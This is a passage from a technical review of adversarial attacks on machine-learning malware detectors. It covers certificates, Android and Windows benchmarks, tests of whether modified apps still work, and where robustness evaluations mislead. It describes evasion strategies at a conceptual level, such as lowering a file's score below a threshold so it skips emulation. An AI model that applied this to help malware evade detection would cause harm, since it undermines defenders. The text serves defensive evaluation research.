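where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is a straight-line distance across the controlled features, after scaling. Li uses 200 copies. If all of them agree, the cautious lower limit on p is 96.6%, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 1.83 = 0.46. An attacker who changes each of 14 features by up to 0.05 moves the flow by at most 0.05 × √14 = 0.19, so the certificate covers the attack. Changes of 0.15 per feature could move it by 0.56, which is too far.

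With changes of up to 0.05 per feature, certified accuracy was between 55% and 100% on two of the datasets, depending on the model and the noise level. On the third dataset, it was at most 24% with the standard training. It rose to 69% and 76% for two language models after Li increased the noisy training copies from two to four per example.

Adding noise only to the features an attacker controls accounts for only part of these results. The method beat smoothing over all features by as much as 72 percentage points, but that comparison used a model trained with noise only in the controlled features. When the model for all-feature smoothing was trained with noise in all features, the advantage shrank to between 4 and 19 points on one dataset. Smoothing over randomly chosen features, with matching training, came within two points of the method on average. Li concludes that matching the noise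 in training and testing matters most. The choice of features still determines which changes the proof covers, and a certificate for random features would be of little use to a defender.

Real edits can also move a flow outside the certified set. Li argues that dependencies between the controlled features only make the certificate more cautious than necessary, which is correct if no other features change. But the proof holds every other feature fixed, including flow rates and some timing statistics that the attacker influences indirectly. In the earlier example of a ten-packet flow, padding the packets also raised the number of bytes per second. If the detector uses that rate and no noise is added to it, the certificate doesn't apply to the padded flow, however small the other changes are.

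## What robustness tests measure and where they mislead

Most of the defences described so far have no certificate, so the evidence for them comes from attacking a detector and counting the malware that evades it. That count depends on the attack as much as on the detector. The result can change depending on whether the tester edits feature vectors or files, whether the edited files still work, how well the attack searches, and which malware the tester counts.

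### The same detectors against edited vectors and edited apps

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, runs an Android benchmark called ELSA-RAMD that tests detectors in both problem space and feature space. It was the basis of a 2025 competition at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules and the detector that won the feature-space track.

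Entrants train on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. The test set has 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. A detector that flags more than 1% of the harmless apps does not qualify for the robustness tests.

In the feature-space track, the attacker changes up to 25, 50 or 100 of an app's Drebin features. The attacker knows the features and sees the detector's score, but can only add some kinds of feature. The detector that finds the most malware after 100 changes wins. In the problem-space track, the attacker edits the app itself by adding content from harmless apps or hiding existing components. The attacker again changes at most 100 features, and drops any edit that stops the app from being rebuilt.

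The table shows the share of malware detected.

| Detector | Harmless apps flagged | No attack | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features | Real apps edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
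| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.8% |

SVM-CB limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network trained on new apps in stages, in a way meant to preserve its earlier correct predictions.

SecSVM and C-PCT rank in opposite order on the feature-space and problem-space tracks. After 100 changes to the feature vector, SecSVM detects 5.4% of malware and C-PCT almost none. When the attack edits real apps, C-PCT detects three times as much as SecSVM. This is probably because C-PCT relies on features that are easy to change in a vector but harder to change with the available edits. A defender who saw only the feature-space results would choose SecSVM, the weaker defence against this attack on apps.

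DeepTrust came first in both tests, although it was not an official entry in the problem-space track. Its reported 266% advantage over SecSVM is a relative figure. After 100 feature changes, DeepTrust detected 14.5 percentage points more of the malware than SecSVM but still missed four-fifths of it.

### How DeepTrust decides, and what the attacker sees

DeepTrust uses two neural networks. Both have adversarial training, one with stronger settings than the other. The strong network also learns from softened labels, which mix the true label with a random forest's score. An app goes through these steps:

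1. If the strong network gives the app a score of at least 0.78, DeepTrust flags it.
2. Otherwise, if the weaker network gives it at least 0.5, DeepTrust flags it.
3. If neither condition holds, a further check, trained on harmless apps, determines whether to accept the weaker network's "harmless" verdict.
4. If the check does not accept it, DeepTrust returns to the strong network's score and flags the app if that is at least 0.5.

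For example, an app that scores 0.6 on the strong network and 0.3 on the weaker one gets past the first two steps. DeepTrust then passes the app if the check accepts the 0.3 score, and flags it if the decision goes back to the 0.6 score.

The attacker sees only the score from the network that made the decision, which can mislead a search. Suppose some malware scores 0.80 on the strong network and 0.95 on the weaker one, and the attacker sees 0.80. An edit then lowers the strong network's score to 0.77, so the weaker network decides and the attacker sees 0.95. A search that favours lower scores would tend to discard this edit, even though it got the malware past the first step.

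Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues intend this unpredictability as part of the defence. But an attacker who knew the design could target both networks' scores directly, and neither track included such an adaptive attacker. The problem-space attack got 95% of initially detected malware past Drebin and less than 1% past DeepTrust. Some of that difference may be due to the attack's search being misdirected. The team also chose its training settings by running the competition's feature-space attack on validation data, so the detector was already tuned against that attack.

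Which defence ranks higher can also depend on the number of changes allowed. After 25 changes, the strong network on its own detected 47.0% of malware and the full system detected 43.3%. After 100 changes, the strong network detected 12.4% and the full system detected 19.9%. The strong network alone would not have qualified for the competition, because it flagged 1.7% of harmless apps.

The team relaxed the 1% limit on false positives for its other comparisons, which makes them harder to interpret. In one, they placed an ordinary network between two uses of an adversarially trained one. Detection after 25 changes rose from 31.4% to 40.1%, but the false positive rate rose from 1.06% to 1.66%. Averaging the two networks' scores instead lowered detection to 21.3% and false positives to 0.52%. Some of the apparent robustness therefore comes simply from flagging more apps. The design also seems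 to help, because with a different adversarially trained network, the sequence raised detection after 50 changes from 17.6% to 21.1% while false positives fell from 1.56% to 1.20%.

### Whether the modified app still works

The problem-space track checks that a modified app can be rebuilt, which does not show that the app still does harm. Scano and colleagues applied a stricter test to their own attack, DroidBreaker, and to earlier attacks.

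They ran the original and the modified app on a phone for four minutes each, with a program that worked through the app's screens in the same order both times. A modified app passed if it met three conditions:

- The phone's logs showed no fatal error.
- The logs showed no sign that the inserted code, which should stay inactive, had run.
- Every monitored API call that the original app made also appeared in the modified app's record.

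The table shows how many apps passed each level of testing. The last column is the full test.

| Attack | Rebuilt and installed | No errors in logs | Same API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker, white-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original software | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
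| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

(The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack.) The 2020 attack ADE could not produce any apps from the new data, so Scano and colleagues tested apps that ADE's developers had published.

Whether an app installed was a very poor guide to whether it worked. After one repair, all 100 of the apps from Pierazzi and colleagues' attack installed, but none of the 50 that Scano and colleagues ran worked. This doesn't prove that the apps in the original study were broken, because the software is sensitive to the versions of the Android tools around it. With both repairs, the attack still evaded Drebin and SecSVM every time. These detectors can therefore be evaded, as the original study concluded, but evading them with working apps takes more care than its success rates suggested.

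The stricter test can also be wrong. If malicious behaviour doesn't start within four minutes, there are no API calls from it to compare, so an edit could break it without the test detecting the change. The test can also fail an app that works. Scano and colleagues attribute two of DroidBreaker's four failures to the monitoring software, which could not reconstruct all the calls.

Counting broken apps as successful evasions makes a detector look weaker than it is. AdvDroidZero got 84% of malware past Drebin on apps from 2018, but only 56% of its modified apps passed the full functionality test. Scano and colleagues multiply evasion rates by pass rates to estimate that 48% of attacks produce an app that both evades Drebin and works. This assumes that apps that evade Drebin work as often as the rest.

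### Weak searches and short lists of edits

A poor attack can also make a detector look stronger than it is. Scano and colleagues ran AdvDroidZero and DroidBreaker on the competition's apps, with 40 queries to the detector per app. The figures in brackets are their estimates for working apps.

| Detector | AdvDroidZero | DroidBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 31% (18%) | 96% (88%) |
| SecSVM | 33% (19%) | 95% (87%) |
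| APIGraph | 30% (17%) | 85% (78%) |

APIGraph uses the meanings of API calls to recognise malware as it evolves. All three detectors resist about two-thirds of AdvDroidZero's attacks, but DroidBreaker shows that none of them offers much protection.

The two attacks differ in the edits they can make and in how they search. A separate experiment tested the first step of DroidBreaker's search, a few queries that identify which kinds of edit affect the detector most. With this step, DroidBreaker got about 70% of malware past APIGraph within ten queries. Without it, the attack did much worse and hardly improved over its last 15 queries, although the same edits were available. A tester who had left the step out could easily have concluded that APIGraph was robust.

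The list of edits can mislead in the same way, as REPLICANT showed by giving the attacker code fragments that training had not covered.

Scano and colleagues also submitted original and DroidBreaker-modified apps to VirusTotal's roughly 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the modified ones. Re-signing the original apps with a different certificate, with no other change, lowered the figure from 27% to 22%. Without this comparison, the whole drop to 13% would have looked like the effect of DroidBreaker's code edits.

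### A detector that adapts every month

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests whether a detector stays robust when it is updated to follow concept drift. The detector it tests, AdvDA, converts Windows programs into images and classifies them with a neural network. Each month, AdvDA combines older labelled programs with 500 newly labelled ones and learns to represent both sets in a similar way, so that patterns learned from old malware help it recognise new malware.

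The older malware came from March to May 2024. The researchers adapted the detector to one month's programs and tested it on the next month's, giving five tests from August to December. They repeated each test at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

The researchers hardened AdvDA against each of two attacks in several ways and tested every version against both. PGD, a white-box attack, slightly changed every pixel of the image without producing a program. MalGuise, a black-box attack, modified the executable while preserving what it does, then converted the result into an image. The table gives averages over the five months and three false positive rates.

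| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Malware detected, no attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.2 hours |
| Small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.9 hours |
| Large pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.9 hours |
| Modified executables, new month only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.8 hours |
| Modified executables, old and new | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 hours |

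The PGD column is for pixel changes as large as those in the third row. Training on small changes cut PGD's success rate to 3.2% when the attack was limited to changes of that size, but not when it could make changes four times as large.

Robustness did not carry over in either direction. PGD evaded both detectors trained on modified executables every time, at all three false positive rates. Training on pixel changes gave no consistent protection against MalGuise, and at false positive rates of 1% and 2%, nearly all of the pixel-trained detectors did about as badly as the undefended one or worse. Their averages in the MalGuise column differ slightly, but by less than the month-to-month variation in the results.

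For someone defending against real files, the MalGuise results matter more. But 12.9% is not strong evidence that the undefended detector is robust. On the same malware, MalGuise succeeded against MalConv more than 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that AdvDA's image network is largely insensitive to small local changes, which gives the attack's search little guidance. Another attack might make changes that do affect the network's output.

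All these tests attack a detector that has just been updated with unmodified malware. In deployment, some of the attacker's files may reach the training data, which can greatly change the result, as it did for the version of MalSets without the weight constraint.

### Malware that the detector had already missed

MalGuise has its lowest success rate against the detector in the last row of the table, but that detector finds less than a third of malware before any attack. Attack success rate counts only malware that was detected at first, so a detector can achieve a low rate by detecting only the most obvious malware.

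Suppose a tester tries two detectors on the same 1,000 malicious files.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 900 | 300 |
| Evade detection once modified | 270 | 15 |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 5% |
| Still detected | 630 | 285 |

A detects more than twice as many files under attack as B does, even though B looks six times as robust by attack success rate. An attacker facing B could use any of the 700 files it misses without modifying them.

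Li and colleagues partly address this by attacking only the malware that all nine of their detectors find, so no detector gains an advantage from being tested on easier files than its rivals. In the example, if A also detects all of B's 300 files, the tester would attack both detectors with those 300. A might then miss 30 and B 15, giving the attack a success rate of 10% against A and 5% against B. The comparison is fairer, but B still scores better because the test leaves out the 600 files that only A detects.

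The shared set can also be very small, because the weakest detector largely determines its size. In the AdvDA study it ranged from 54 to 541 files. With only 54 files, a single evasion changes the success rate by almost two percentage points.

ELSA-RAMD avoids the problem by reporting the share of all malware detected before and after the attack. In an extreme case, Scano and colleagues instead left MaMaDroid out of their tests on the competition's apps, where it detected only 36% of malware before any attack.

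### Thirty Windows detectors on one scale

Robustness is only one of the things a buyer needs to know about a detector. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 Windows detectors on the same programs, all from 2017 or earlier, and gave each detector four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Accuracy** is F1 on test programs from the same collection.
- **Later programs** is F1 on programs from 2019 to 2022.
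- **Robustness** is the average share of modified malware detected as the number of changed bytes grows from almost none to several megabytes.
- **Speed** is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average number of seconds needed to classify a program on an ordinary processor.

The overall score is the mean of the four. The table shows a selection of the detectors.

| Detector | Accuracy | Later programs | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
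|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, Ember features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, chunk voting | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| MalConv, chunk voting | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| MalConv, random deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
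| Image network, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

These detectors differ little in accuracy on programs similar to those they were trained on. MalConv matches the decision trees there but does far worse on later programs and under attack. The decision trees' results support using features designed by experts, at least with about 600,000 training programs.

Both certified defences, chunk voting and random deletion, made BBDnn and MalConv less robust in EXE-Bench. Chunk voting had worked well in an earlier test, but against much smaller additions. Some of EXE-Bench's attacks insert megabytes of material from harmless programs, far more than the certificates cover, and every chunk of it can add a vote for "harmless".

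Resisting small changes also adds almost nothing to the robustness score. If the largest change were one megabyte, detecting every file with up to 128 changed bytes would add about 0.0001 to the score. A defender who worries mainly about small changes would need a different measure.

The image network's score of 0.01 casts more doubt on AdvDA's apparent resistance to MalGuise, because AdvDA uses the same type of network. EXE-Bench's image network failed even against the weakest attacks, which rewrite part of a file's header or insert a few kilobytes after it. AdvDA was trained differently and might do better, but it needs testing against such attacks before anyone relies on the 12.9%.

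BBDnn may also seem robust partly because it reads only about 100 kilobytes of a program, so it misses much of the inserted content. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might affect it more. Because attacking the certified detectors directly would have taken too much computing time, they tested those detectors with files made against other detectors. This probably makes the certified detectors look more robust than they are, yet they still ranked poorly. The comparison leaves out adversarially trained detectors because training them at this scale would have taken too long.

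An overall score doesn't show how much the ranking depends on the score's weights. BBDnn with random deletion takes about three seconds per program, which gives it a speed score of 0.05 and puts it 22nd out of 30. Without the speed score, it would be fourth, and a company that scans files overnight might reasonably prefer that ranking.

### Testing one stage or the whole system

Commercial antivirus products usually combine several detectors. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-stage system called OBELISK to study how the stages interact. OBELISK first compares a program with signatures of known malware and a list of known harmless files. Decision trees then examine the file without running it. If the result is uncertain, the system runs the program in an emulator, and a neural network classifies its behaviour.

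Testing one stage alone can make the system look weaker than it is. An attacker might fool the decision trees by adding content from harmless programs, but if that content matches a malware signature, the system will still detect the file. Testing one stage can also make the system look stronger than it is, because attackers can concentrate on the files that get past every stage.

Ponte and colleagues therefore define four attackers. One knows nothing about the system and prepares files against a substitute. Another knows the signatures, a third has a copy of the decision trees, and the fourth has both. Attackers who knew more evaded the system more effectively.

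The most useful finding concerns when the system stops analysing a file. A simple system flags files above one threshold and runs all the others in the emulator, which is slow because most files are harmless. OBELISK can instead use two thresholds, δ and 1 − δ, and run only the files that score between them. With δ = 0.01, it passes a file that scores 0.005 and flags one that scores 0.995, without emulating either.

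This saves a great deal of computation and only slightly reduces detection on unmodified files. It also gives attackers a new target, because attackers who lower a malicious file's score to 0.01 keep it from reaching the emulator. Malware that scores 0.9, which a single threshold would probably have caught, may now be cleared by the emulator.

The same filtering can also shrink the decision trees' training set from 100,212 files to 79,319, by leaving out those that the signatures or the list of harmless files already settle. The researchers found that training on less data weakened robustness further. Attacks also slowed the system down, so an attacker can hinder the defender even when the final stage catches the malware.

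None of the attacks targeted the emulator stage, because the researchers found no stable public software for attacking detectors of this kind. They also left out files that failed during processing, including those the emulator could not run. A product in use has to pass or block such files, the same problem it has with files its parser can't read.
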